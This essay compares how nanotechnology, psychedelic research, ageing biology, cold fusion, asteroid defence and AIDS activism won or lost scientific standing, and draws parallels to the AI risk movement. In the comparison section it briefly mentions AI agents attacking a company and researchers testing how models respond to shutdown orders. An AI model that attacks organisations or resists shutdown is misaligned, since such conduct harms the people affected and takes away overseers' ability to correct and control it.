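*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) is the fullest study of what happened next. It covers American nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005 and draws on interviews with 16 people, including futurists, scientists, officials and lobbyists, as well as 52 Foresight newsletters, 262 items from the journal *Science*, the records of 12 congressional hearings and 327 news stories. Futurists and popular culture dominated the news stories for most of the 1990s, and many of them were reviews of science fiction novels. So readers learned to expect great things of nanotechnology before most scientists used the word.

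Scientists gave the word "nanotechnology" a different meaning, using it for any work on matter smaller than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which included a great deal of existing physics, chemistry and materials science. Their leading spokesman was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. He had read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later told Drexler that it was "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". He also spoke at Foresight's conferences in 1995 and 1997. Journalists already treated the two men differently. MIT Technology Review assured readers that Smalley's ideas were "no ravings from the latest trendy 'futurist'".

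Congress was increasing budgets for medical research while those for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a nanotechnology programme was a way to get politicians excited about these fields. Smalley told Congress in 1999 that "we are about to enter a golden new era". In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multibillion-dollar research programme. In his speech he quoted a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman about arranging atoms one by one. Few people had remembered the talk until Drexler presented it as the origin of the field.

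The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians thought they were funding Drexler's molecular manufacturing, while the scientists had more modest aims, such as stain-free trousers. It is harder to tell whether the scientists would have got the money without him. The physicist Richard Jones argues in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011) that the contributing fields were well developed before anyone grouped them together, and that Drexler's book offered few details that laboratory research could build on. *The Ennobling Unity of Science and Technology*, a history of materials research at the US Department of Energy, found that "nanotechnology" was one of several labels that scientists there considered to make their work politically attractive, so they might well have found another. Granqvist and Laurila show that the futurists' stories helped to win attention,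 but a single case can't show that the funding depended on them.

### "The lunatic fringe"

Three months after Clinton's speech, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy, who had spoken at Foresight events, warned that nanotechnology and other new technologies could wipe out humanity. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, told *Science* that researchers needed to "divorce" themselves "from the lunatic fringe". Foresight published safety guidelines that June, but scientists largely ignored them.

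The alarm kept spreading anyway. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, about a murderous swarm of nanomachines, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies. In January 2003 ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that monitors new technologies, repeated the futurists' concerns in a report, and Prince Charles and others then expressed worry.

Granqvist and Laurila argue that scientists couldn't easily tell the public that the futurists' dangers were unrelated to their work, because they had gained support by using the famous word "nanotechnology" and some of the futurists' promises. They continued to call nanotechnology revolutionary, and chemists even discussed "self-replication", though they meant something quite different by it than Drexler did. In April 2003 a congressional committee held a hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society. According to the hearing record, Joy's essay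 and Crichton's novel had helped trigger the debate. Peterson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified, and their long-term fears took up more of the discussion than toxic particles did. They also raised the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and begins to direct itself.

Granqvist and Laurila conclude that sociologists have overestimated boundary-work, because scientists can't control what a popular idea means to everyone else. Their conclusion is persuasive about the public, but the scientists' boundary-work succeeded among the people who awarded grants. Foresight received no government money, and no futurists took part in the national initiative's own workshop on social questions that December.

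### The argument over fingers

Smalley had meanwhile tried to end the scare by showing that assemblers were impossible. According to the subtitle of his September 2001 *Scientific American* article, "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", "the simple answer" to how soon they would arrive was "never". He pictured an assembler as a robot that picked up atoms one at a time. An atom's behaviour in a reaction depends on its neighbours, so the robot would also need to hold several neighbouring atoms, each with its own finger. But the fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would not all fit. This was the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would tend to bond to the finger holding it, so the robot could not let go.

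Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule and press it against a chosen place on the object it was building. A bond would form there, while the molecule's other atoms stayed attached to their neighbours. He argued that fingers can't be necessary, because enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry in cells without them.

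That December, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter with three others, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said enzymes need water and therefore can't make steel or silicon crystals. If Drexler wanted enzyme-like tools that worked without water, he would have to explain a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

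Drexler answered that his design was a miniature factory with conveyors and computer-controlled arms, and that it contained no enzymes or swarms of roaming robots. He said the factory would prevent most of the unwanted reactions that occur when dissolved molecules collide at random in a flask, because its machines would bring together only the intended molecules, at the intended angle. Smalley was unconvinced. He said that pushing two molecules together usually causes a different reaction from the one you want, because the atoms have to follow a particular path and a simple arm can't guide them along it. He thought that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably in such a machine.

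Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley had attacked a device that didn't appear in Drexler's technical proposals. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong, since some enzymes work in organic solvents. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reports a 2004 letter in which Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim. But the point about the short list was serious. A machine that can perform a few reactions may not be able to perform enough different reactions, with few enough errors, to build a copy of itself. Drexler had calculations to support his view but no working device.

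In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well molecular manufacturing would work, and it favoured funding researchers who could test the idea experimentally. The committee did not rule the technology out, but its conclusion gave little support to Kurzweil (2003), who expected in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that the technology would be fighting poverty and disease by the 2020s. Nobody has built an assembler, but no government seems to have paid for the coordinated engineering programme that Drexler said it would require.

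Smalley and Drexler were also arguing about how the public would react to nanotechnology. Smalley ended by describing a visit to Houston schools, where nearly half the pupils' essays he read assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. According to Baum, he also believed that talk of danger threatened public support for the field. Drexler thought that false reassurance would eventually cause a worse backlash. He noted in *Toward closure* (2003) that in 1999, when scientists were still asking Congress for the money, Smalley had himself endorsed the goal of building with atom-by-atom control.

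### The magazines in the middle

*Chemical & Engineering News* is the American Chemical Society's news magazine. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, call such publications "para-scientific media" because they have close ties to scientific journals but also address readers outside a specialty. They argue that these magazines helped to create the exchange between Drexler and Smalley, which historians had tended to treat as a quarrel between two scientists. In their account, both men used the magazine to do boundary-work. Its editors used the two men to reduce complicated uncertainties to two irreconcilable positions, which attracted readers. Kaplan and Radin also argue that journalists at such magazines influenced policy and the direction of research.

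The printed feature supports their description. Baum introduced Drexler and Smalley as two of nanotechnology's "biggest advocates", then asked them to argue over whether assemblers were "physically possible". A reader could easily miss the intermediate possibilities, such as a machine that makes a few useful products but can't copy itself. Many kinds of scientists now did work that counted as nanotechnology, and most of them didn't need assemblers. Two advocates couldn't represent them all.

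The format helped both men. It put Drexler on equal terms with a Nobel laureate in the chemists' own magazine, and it gave Smalley the last word. The Foresight Institute proudly showed its followers the picture of molecular manufacturing on the cover. In January, the magazine ran four pages of readers' letters under the title *Drexler and Smalley* (2004).

Other magazines had been choosing spokesmen for years. In 1990 the *Whole Earth Review* ran a four-part debate that opened with a technical critique of Drexler by Garfinkel (1990), a journalist, and the editors remarked that such critiques had been "nonexistent in the public discourse". By 2003 the critics were much more prominent. In *clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a writer for a nanotechnology trade magazine complained that Smalley had been raised "to the rank of the gods".

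The exchange's influence on policy is harder to demonstrate. The national initiative was almost four years old when the exchange appeared, and President Bush signed a law authorising more nanotechnology research two days later, so the exchange can't have shaped either decision. The *clash of nanotech titans* post said the government had already ruled out molecular manufacturing as impossible and not worth studying. More likely, the exchange publicised a boundary officials had already drawn, although earlier coverage, including Smalley's 2001 article, could have helped them draw it.

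### Who got what

The scientists got the public funding for nanotechnology, which grew tenfold in both the United States and the European Union between 2000 and 2005. American agencies have spent more than $40 billion through the national initiative. The funding did not create a unified discipline, since most researchers went on calling themselves physicists or chemists. About 4% of the federal money went to education, outreach and research on ethical, legal and social questions, according to Physics Today's *the larger world of nano*.

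Drexler lost his standing as a spokesman for the field he had made famous. Jones says that some popular histories leave him out almost entirely, and considers this a serious mistake. Jones criticised Drexler's approach in the debates over nanotechnology, which is some reason to trust that judgement. According to Jones, Drexler had a doctorate from MIT but had never been "socialised into any of the relevant scientific communities", and his association with cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and transhumanism increased scientists' distrust.

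Drexler's followers tried to keep their own vocabulary, switching to "molecular nanotechnology" and then "molecular manufacturing" as scientists took over each term. Peterson predicted in 1998 that "we'll probably have to keep migrating". After the exchange with Smalley they talked less about replication, and in 2005 Foresight adopted the much blander mission of ensuring that nanotechnology was beneficial. The movement survives on a small scale. J. Storrs Hall's *Nanotechnology* (2024) still explains the subject to policymakers.

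Fear of replicators faded without anyone settling whether they were possible. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of molecular manufacturing, argued that a nanofactory wouldn't need free-roaming replicators. Grey goo could therefore hardly happen by accident, they argued, though someone might still build it on purpose. By then scientists had turned public attention to the more ordinary hazard of very small particles, which can be toxic in ways that larger pieces of the same material are not. Factories were already producing these particles for goods such as sunscreen.

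Public alarm about an imaginary machine helped push governments to regulate that real but much smaller hazard, though slowly. After Prince Charles spoke out, the British government commissioned a report from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which in 2004 recommended more research on nanoparticles and tighter rules for them. The European Union has required cosmetics makers to label nanomaterials since 2013 and has applied specific rules to them under its main chemicals law since 2020. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered companies to report on the nanoscale materials they made.

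### Shared origins with AI risk

The two movements share people as well as a similar history. *Engines of Creation* listed "thinking machines" alongside replicating assemblers as basic threats to life on Earth. Hal Finney, a programmer, posted excerpts from Smalley's 2001 article to the Extropians' mailing list, where Yudkowsky had also written regularly. In *Re*, Finney (2001) told the list that the article contained little new for anyone who knew Smalley's views. Drexler later joined Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote about AI safety.

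The popular movements around nanotechnology and AI risk both began with futurists who promised enormous benefits and warned of extinction, and science fiction made their ideas easy to understand and to mock. The founders of both movements also lost control of what their terms meant. "AI safety" came to cover discrimination and trade with China, much as "nanotechnology" came to cover sunscreen. Critics of both movements wanted attention to move from extinction to harms that were already happening. That request was easier to justify for nanotechnology, because nobody had built anything resembling a molecular assembler.

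Open Philanthropy, the AI safety field's largest funder, noticed early that the field resembled nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy (2014) investigated nanotechnology as a possible cause of global catastrophe. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher there and a former head of MIRI, studied how young fields grow, choosing several cases for their likeness to AI risk. He concluded that advocates of molecular nanotechnology had plausibly held back their own field. They had courted the public before doing much technical work and had disparaged the chemists whose help they needed.

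Muehlhauser's account is probably part of the explanation, though he described his look at the case as quick and impressionistic. Smalley admired Drexler's book and spoke at his conferences for years after the popular campaign began, so the campaign didn't put him off at first. He was criticising the futurists by 1999, when the funding was close, and did so much more forcefully after Joy's essay seemed to threaten it. The Foresight Institute also attributes his criticism to the funding, though it was hardly neutral. Muehlhauser's lesson is about manners and timing, but Smalley also had a financial reason to disown the futurists, which better manners might not have removed.

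### Where the comparison breaks down

Drexler's movement had very little money. Foresight's best-known award was a $250,000 prize, and a sister organisation gave small research grants. The futurists therefore had no way to keep scientists working on their version of nanotechnology once the government chose to fund a different one. AI safety has kept its large donors, so researchers who accept the movement's central worry can make a career of working on it even if a government agency dislikes them.

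People from the AI movement also helped found the leading companies and still work in them. Zyvex, a firm affiliated with Foresight, was the nearest equivalent in nanotechnology, but it never had comparable influence. Outsiders can dismiss a warning from Evan Hubinger at Anthropic as marketing, but they can't say he has never worked on the technology.

The most important difference from nanotechnology is that capable AI exists. Smalley could reject both the promises and the dangers Drexler described by arguing that nobody would ever build an assembler. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars was a milder version of that argument, and it is much less convincing now that AI agents have attacked a company. The danger is still partly a forecast, since no AI has taken control from humans, and someone can accept that AI systems are powerful but doubt that they will take control. But researchers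 can now test how models respond to an order to shut down, whereas they never had a grey goo replicator to test.

Eminent scientists also took different sides in nanotechnology than they have in AI. Richard Smalley, nanotechnology's best-known Nobel laureate, led the attack on the futurists, and their most famous ally, Joy, was a computer scientist rather than a nanotechnologist. In AI, Hinton and Bengio are among those warning of catastrophic risk.

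Nanoscientists had an unusually strong reason to silence talk of catastrophe, because they depended on public money and remembered how European consumers had turned against genetically modified food. AI companies rely mainly on private investors, who bought Anthropic's shares despite Hubinger's warning.

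## What happened to other fields with disreputable associations?

Nanotechnology researchers kept the field's name, which Drexler had made famous, but distanced themselves from him. Researchers in other fields have also had to deal with an embarrassing founder or a discredited early claim. Psychedelic researchers blame one man for their field's long suspension. Biologists of ageing condemned a rival whose goal many of them shared. Physicists rejected cold fusion, though a few have recently begun studying a more modest version. Asteroid scientists talked to weapons laboratories, and AIDS activists learned enough science to join the committees that ran the drug trials.

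### Psychedelic research and the "Anti-Leary"

From the late 1940s, psychiatrists gave LSD to patients as an aid to psychotherapy and a treatment for alcoholism. Timothy Leary, a psychologist at Harvard, began experimenting with psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, in 1960. Harvard dismissed him in 1963, and he spent much of the decade urging young Americans to take LSD. Congress put psychedelics in the most restricted class of drugs in 1970, and within a few years research with patients had almost stopped.

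The sociologist Danielle Giffort planned to write about how governments, science and the media had shaped psychedelic science. But the researchers she interviewed kept giving her a simpler explanation, Timothy Leary, as she explains in the OPEN Foundation's *The Legitimation of Psychedelic Science*. She organised her book *Acid Revival* (2020) around that story. The book draws on anonymous interviews with 40 researchers, according to Psymposia's *"Acid Revival" portrays a resurrected scientific field*. Giffort told the drug historians' blog Points (2020) that they said Leary had "contaminated" and "poisoned" their science. Several said they tried to behave as the "Anti-Leary".

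This is expulsion in Gieryn's sense, although it happened after Leary's death in 1996. Giffort calls him the field's "impure scientist". Leary used loose methods, took the drugs he was studying, mixed science with spirituality and joined the counterculture. Other researchers had done much the same before him. In the early years, psychiatrists even recommended taking LSD oneself, because they thought it imitated psychosis and would help them understand their patients.

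Giffort focuses on how the story about Leary serves the researchers who tell it, and doesn't try to settle how far he was to blame. Researchers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Drug Enforcement Administration, so blaming a dead psychologist is more convenient than blaming the regulators. They also use the story as a guide to how to behave. They run placebo-controlled trials and keep quiet about their own drug use, though many of those Giffort met thought personal experience made them better at looking after patients.

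They have also kept some of Leary's ideas, including his emphasis on the patient's state of mind and surroundings, with good reason. In the 1960s, one team of more conventional scientists gave LSD to patients, strapped them to hospital beds and left them alone for hours. The patients had terrible experiences, and some researchers concluded that the drug did not work.

The sober approach helped the field make considerable progress. In 2017 the FDA gave MDMA (ecstasy) a special status meant to speed up its development as an aid to therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. In August 2024, however, it refused to approve the treatment and asked the manufacturer, Lykos Therapeutics, for another large trial. Most participants could tell whether they had taken MDMA or a placebo, so their hopes could account for some of the improvement. The FDA's advisers also worried about gaps in the safety records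 and about misconduct by therapists in an earlier trial. Lykos had grown out of an advocacy group that had campaigned for MDMA since 1986, and critics, including some members of Psymposia, thought its staff were too committed to the drug to test it fairly.

Distancing the field from Leary could not solve the placebo problem, which comes from the drug's obvious effects. But the refusal didn't make the subject disreputable again. The FDA had assessed the evidence and asked for more, as it does with other drugs. That December the US Department of Veterans Affairs announced funding for a study of MDMA therapy, its first grant for psychedelic therapy since the 1960s. In June 2025 the company Compass Pathways reported that synthetic psilocybin had beaten a placebo in a large trial on severe depression, by 3.6 points on a 60-point scale. The benefit is modest, and unblinding could explain part of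 it too.

### Ageing research condemns a programme and shares its goal

People have sold elixirs of youth for centuries, and scientists who study ageing have long worried that the public would confuse them with the sellers. By the 1990s American clinics were offering hormones and supplements as "anti-ageing medicine", and their practitioners had founded an academy that held conferences and issued certificates. Fifty-one scientists signed a statement in 2002 saying that no product on the market had been proved to slow human ageing.

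In a 2003 article, the political scientist Robert Binstock called this campaign a war and explained it as boundary-work. He thought researchers on ageing, who had gained a federal institute only in 1974, were protecting their hard-won standing and funding. Because some of them also hoped to slow ageing, they objected to selling treatments without evidence but not to the aim itself. They were still right about the evidence, since the clinics were selling treatments that nobody had shown to work.

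Aubrey de Grey was harder to classify. He trained as a computer scientist, and his programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, treated ageing as seven kinds of damage that medicine could learn to repair. He published in journals and wasn't selling pills, but he told reporters that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be alive. Twenty-eight scientists replied in the journal *EMBO Reports* in 2005. They said none of his proposed therapies had extended the life of any organism, and that informed scientists did not respect the programme.

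*MIT Technology Review* then helped fund a $20,000 prize for any molecular biologist who could show that de Grey's programme was too wrong to deserve debate. The judges, who included the geneticist Craig Venter, decided in 2006 that nobody had done so. They also thought de Grey had not made a convincing case for his ideas, which were untested.

The evidence that helped the subject most came from de Grey's critics. In 2009 three American laboratories reported that rapamycin, a drug doctors use after organ transplants, made mice live longer even when treatment began late in life. David Harrison, the study's first author, and Huber Warner, who had helped set up the testing programme, had both signed the statement against de Grey. The laboratories followed the same protocol at the same time, so a sceptic couldn't easily dismiss the result as one team's mistake.

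Investment followed, with Google founding the ageing company Calico in 2013 and Altos Labs starting in 2022 with $3 billion. A widely cited 2013 review listed nine "hallmarks" of ageing that overlap a good deal with de Grey's seven kinds of damage. De Grey remained marginal in the field, and his own foundation dismissed him in 2021 during an investigation into allegations of sexual harassment. Investors' interest shows that the subject is now respectable, but no trial has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in people.

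### Cold fusion and the reputation trap

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had passed a current through heavy water, using a palladium electrode, and got more heat than any chemical reaction could produce. They concluded that nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, were fusing at room temperature. If so, the world might have cheap, clean power. Most of the laboratories that rushed to repeat the experiment failed, and within months cold fusion had become a well-known example of bad science.

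Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who argued that extinction from AI deserves attention even if it is unlikely, thinks scientists have put cold fusion in a "reputation trap". He means that the subject is so discredited that anyone who takes it seriously loses standing, so it goes unexamined. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) calls the reasoning behind this circular. Scientists ignore new results because they consider cold fusion pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because experiments failed decades ago.

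Price doesn't object to reputation traps in general, since they save scientists from wasting time. He thinks they do harm when wrongly dismissing an idea would do great damage and wrongly pursuing it would do little. He had catastrophic risk in mind as well as energy. When he, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn were planning Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, Price remarked that some of its subjects seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that was why the project was important. They decided to use Cambridge's name to offset that impression.

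#### Was the rejection fair?

In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue that the rejection of cold fusion was hasty and careless. Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to copy their experiment, so most of the "failed replications" were different experiments. The two chemists reportedly saw excess heat in only 10% to 20% of their electrodes, while a well-known failed replication at MIT tested only one electrode. If those figures are right, a single electrode would show nothing at least 80% of the time even if the effect were real. A laboratory would need to test between 14 and 29 electrodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once.

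Supporters of cold fusion have a problem if the effect appears only now and then for unknown reasons, because no failed experiment can then count against it. Norman Ramsey, a Nobel laureate who co-chaired a US government review in 1989, wrote that "any good experiment that fails to find cold fusion can be discounted" as not working for unknown reasons. His panel opposed a special programme but favoured modest funding for careful experiments. One of *Nature*'s editors, by contrast, wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have killed the idea sooner.

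Physicists also had substantive grounds for distrust. Ordinary fusion at the power Fleischmann and Pons claimed should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone nearby. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold* also reports that the chemists' draft paper showed a peak in gamma radiation at about 2.5 million electronvolts. After someone pointed out that fusion neutrons should produce a peak at 2.2 million, the published paper showed it at 2.2 million, with no explanation for the change.

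#### Life inside the trap

The sociologist Bart Simon studied the continued work on cold fusion in his 2002 book, *Undead Science*. According to Britz's review, also titled *Undead Science*, Simon's main point is that cold fusion died for mainstream scientists but survived in a parallel community. Some of its members diverted grant money, some were retired and worked at home, and others were amateurs.

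Isolation made their work worse. Messinger and colleagues quote the physicist David Goodstein, who had friends on both sides and called cold fusion "a pariah field". Journals rarely published its papers, so the work received little outside criticism, and its researchers avoided criticising one another for fear of helping their enemies. Goodstein thought crackpots flourished in those conditions. Expelling a field can therefore lower the quality of its work, which then seems to justify the expulsion.

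Price's experience shows how hard it is to judge a field from its fringe claims. In 2011 he and a physicist friend bet a dinner on two improbable claims. The friend backed a respected team that had reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Price backed Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer with a chequered past who said he had a working cold fusion reactor. The neutrino result turned out to come from a badly fastened optical cable. In 2015 Price still thought Rossi's prospects were improving and expected cold fusion to be mainstream soon. Rossi's backers later refused to pay an $89 million fee, a lawsuit ended in a settlement, and Price came away from a 2017 demonstration unconvinced. Trusting reputation had misled his friend about the neutrinos, but it would have been a sound way to judge Rossi.

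People who believe in a reputation trap can also treat criticism as evidence of it. Price told readers in 2015 that if they thought him flaky without having studied the evidence, their reaction was a symptom of the trap. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) mentions that a journal had just rejected a paper he co-wrote on attitudes to cold fusion, "as if to prove his point". But journals reject papers for many reasons, and the idea is hard to test if every rejection counts as support for it.

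#### The experiments come back

Two Nobel laureates, Julian Schwinger and Willis Lamb, took cold fusion seriously at the start, but their fame did little to make it respectable. Schwinger resigned from the American Physical Society after reviewers treated his paper with what he called "contempt". Google had more success. From 2015 it paid about 30 scientists to re-examine cold fusion discreetly, with modern equipment. They reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of it.

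Although the result was negative, this careful work made the subject more respectable. It showed that well-known laboratories could study the subject without disgrace and had learned useful things about metals full of hydrogen. The European Union awarded almost €10 million to two projects in 2020, and the description of one cited Google's involvement. The US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research later awarded about $10 million.

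In *The Thunderbird Reactor*, Berlinguette describes how his team from the Google programme next fired deuterium into a palladium target, where some of it fused, and then used electricity to force more deuterium in from the other side. Fusion increased by 15%, but the reactor uses far more energy than it releases. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, Ball considers the team vindicated but says that the experiment is "nothing like those of Fleischmann and Pons", because fusion was already happening before the team added the extra fuel.

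A stranger result appeared in July 2026. Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion materials matter* (2026) reports that researchers at the lab and the University of California, Davis, fired deuterium at thin palladium and titanium foils. Theory predicts that the fusion rate falls sharply below 2.5 kiloelectronvolts, but in some samples it levelled out at roughly a quintillion times the predicted rate. The predicted rate is so close to zero that even this multiple produces very little fusion, and 2.5 kiloelectronvolts is still tens of thousands of times the energy a particle typically has at room temperature. The researchers don't know the cause, but hope the work will lead to better neutron sources for cargo scanners and medicine.

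Scientists therefore consider it legitimate again to study whether a metal can change how often nuclei fuse inside it, but they have not accepted that Fleischmann and Pons produced useful heat on a tabletop. Messinger and colleagues, two of whom work on a project funded by the Department of Energy, think the early critics very probably discarded interesting science. The new experiments give this view some support. They also suggest that it would have been better in 1989 to reject the claim but keep funding research on the question.

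### Asteroid impacts leave the realm of jokes

For a long time people who worried about asteroids complained of a "giggle factor". The danger sounded like a film plot, and most geologists preferred slow explanations to sudden catastrophes. Eugene Shoemaker helped change that around 1960 by finding a mineral in Arizona's Meteor Crater that forms only under extreme pressure, more than a volcano could produce. In 1980 a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, reported a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out. It was rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust and common in asteroids. In 1991 other researchers linked the clay to a huge buried crater in Mexico.

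In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark scars, the largest about as wide as the Earth, which showed that such collisions still happen. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. It opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, three years after a much smaller object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured well over a thousand people. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the threshold for success.

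*Colliding Worlds* (Mellor, 2007) suggests that evidence alone did not overcome the ridicule of the asteroid threat. Mellor argues that the astronomers who promoted the threat modelled their warnings on science fiction in which technology saves the Earth at the last moment. They named their first big search proposal Spaceguard, after a system in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. In Mellor's view, such stories require a weapon at the end, and this drew the astronomers towards people who had weapons to offer. They met repeatedly with scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme, many of whom needed a new purpose after the Cold War. Edward Teller, who helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, attended a workshop on the asteroid threat at Los Alamos in 1992.

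Both accounts can be true, because they explain different things. The craters and the iridium established that large impacts happen and roughly how often. That evidence could not settle whether governments should respond with telescopes, evacuation plans or bombs, so the stories and the weapons scientists could influence people on that question. Their influence on the outcome seems to have been limited, though. Governments paid for telescopes first, and DART, which flew 15 years after Mellor was writing, carried no explosive.

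Some of the worry about weapons remains, because a country that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also learn to push one towards it. Open Forum's *Planet wars*, written before DART reached its target, argues that whether deflection is desirable depends largely on whether activity in space makes war more or less likely. This is now an argument about policy, and people can make it without denying that asteroids are dangerous.

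Officials now take seriously odds of an asteroid impact that people would once have laughed at. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026) recall in *Enabling planetary defense* that astronomers first gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations soon ruled out a collision, but the episode had already prompted calls for international agreements that countries could use at short notice. Researchers who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% cannot settle the question with a few more observations, as the astronomers did.

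### AIDS activists learn the science

The patients and campaigners who wanted a say in AIDS research in the 1980s were dying and had no scientific standing, and many of them belonged to groups that much of the public despised. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein studied how they became credible to researchers.

AIDS activists began by protesting. In October 1988 the protest group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. Protest could only get them meetings, and some activists prepared for these by teaching themselves virology, immunology and statistics. Epstein found that learning the scientific language was the most important of several ways they won credibility. They also persuaded researchers that they spoke for patients, combined moral arguments with technical ones, and took sides in existing scientific disputes.

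Their objections to placebo trials show how these methods worked together. Trial rules often barred participants from taking other medicines, and some trials gave half the patients a dummy pill. Activists said this was cruel to people with a fatal disease and also bad science, because desperate patients cheated. Some had their capsules analysed and shared the real drug with those on the placebo, and others secretly took forbidden medicines. The strict rules were meant to produce clean data, but the cheating made the data partly false. Some statisticians already preferred trials that resembled ordinary medical practice, and they found the activists useful allies.

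By the early 1990s, activists sat on the committees of the government's main network for AIDS trials. Researchers relaxed some of the entry rules, and officials let patients who could not join a trial take certain drugs that were still being tested. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research and had been a frequent target of the protests, became a supporter.

The activists' success also created problems. Epstein describes a growing distance between the activists who had become experts and those who had not. The experts were mostly educated white men. Women and poorer patients had more trouble getting heard. After a large European trial found in 1993 that taking the drug AZT early brought no lasting benefit, a few of the experts who had demanded quick approvals began asking for bigger and slower trials.

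Researchers could not run trials without patients, which gave the activists leverage that would be hard to copy. De Grey had nothing comparable to withhold from biologists, nor did Drexler from chemists.

Epstein's book also covers Peter Duesberg, an eminent virologist at Berkeley who denied that HIV causes AIDS. Most scientists rejected his claim after examining it, and he lost much of his funding. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, nevertheless put him on an advisory panel in 2000 while his government delayed the use of effective drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that more than 330,000 people died because of the delay. Price limits his argument for open-mindedness to cases where following a false lead does little harm, and Duesberg's theory shows why that limit is needed. It also shows that credentials and outsider status can be poor guides to who is right, since the activists,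 who had no credentials, mostly judged better here.

### What made the difference?

| Field | Evidence that others could check | Treatment of the first advocates | Powerful allies | Accepted without them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychedelics | Drug trials, though participants can usually tell what they took | Researchers disown Leary and use some of his ideas | Wealthy donors, and later some government agencies | Largely |
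| Ageing | Longer-lived mice in three laboratories at once | Leading scientists condemned de Grey | A federal institute and technology billionaires | Yes |
| Cold fusion | No dependable experiment for decades, then beam experiments on a narrower question | Physicists ostracised Fleischmann and Pons | Two Nobel laureates, then Google and government funders | Only the narrower question |
| Asteroids | Craters, iridium, the Jupiter collision and measured orbits | Scientists honoured them | NASA, Congress and weapons laboratories | No, they led the way |
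| AIDS activism | Trial results and patients' actual behaviour | Researchers gave them seats on committees | Sympathetic statisticians and officials | No, trials needed patients |

Evidence that opponents could check for themselves seems to have mattered most for whether scientists accepted a subject. Asteroid researchers had the strongest evidence of this kind and gained the most acceptance. Cold fusion, which had the weakest, lost the most credibility. It began to recover when teams designed experiments that other laboratories might be able to repeat. Research on rapamycin did more for the standing of ageing research than years of argument about de Grey. The AIDS activists are a partial exception because they did not produce the trial results, but doctors could confirm their claim that patients were breaking trial rules.

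Allies helped most when they funded research. Physicists took little notice when Schwinger and Lamb endorsed cold fusion, but the field's standing improved when Google provided money and laboratories to study it, even though the finding was negative. Powerful allies can also damage a subject's credibility, as weapons scientists did with asteroid research and MDMA's committed backers did with the FDA's view of their trials.

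The effect of disowning founders is harder to assess. Leary's critics, de Grey's critics and the nanotechnologists who dropped Drexler all saw their subjects prosper afterwards. But in each case better methods or a great deal of money arrived in the same period, so it is impossible to tell whether disowning the founder helped. The cases do show that a subject can flourish without its first advocates when established scientists can do the work in their own laboratories, as ageing biologists could with the mice they already had. Outsiders last longer when they have something that insiders can't replace, as the AIDS activists did.

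### Why these cases give no odds

It would be a mistake to count four or five recoveries and conclude that disreputable fields usually recover. Scholars wrote about these cases because they were dramatic and left plenty of records, and a field that recovers has more people, money and interest in its own past than one that fades away. Suppose that 100 fields began in disgrace and 10 of them later won acceptance. If historians wrote books about 8 of those 10 but only 2 of the 90 failures, a reader of the books would see recovery in 80% of cases when the true rate was 10%. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has compiled the real list.)

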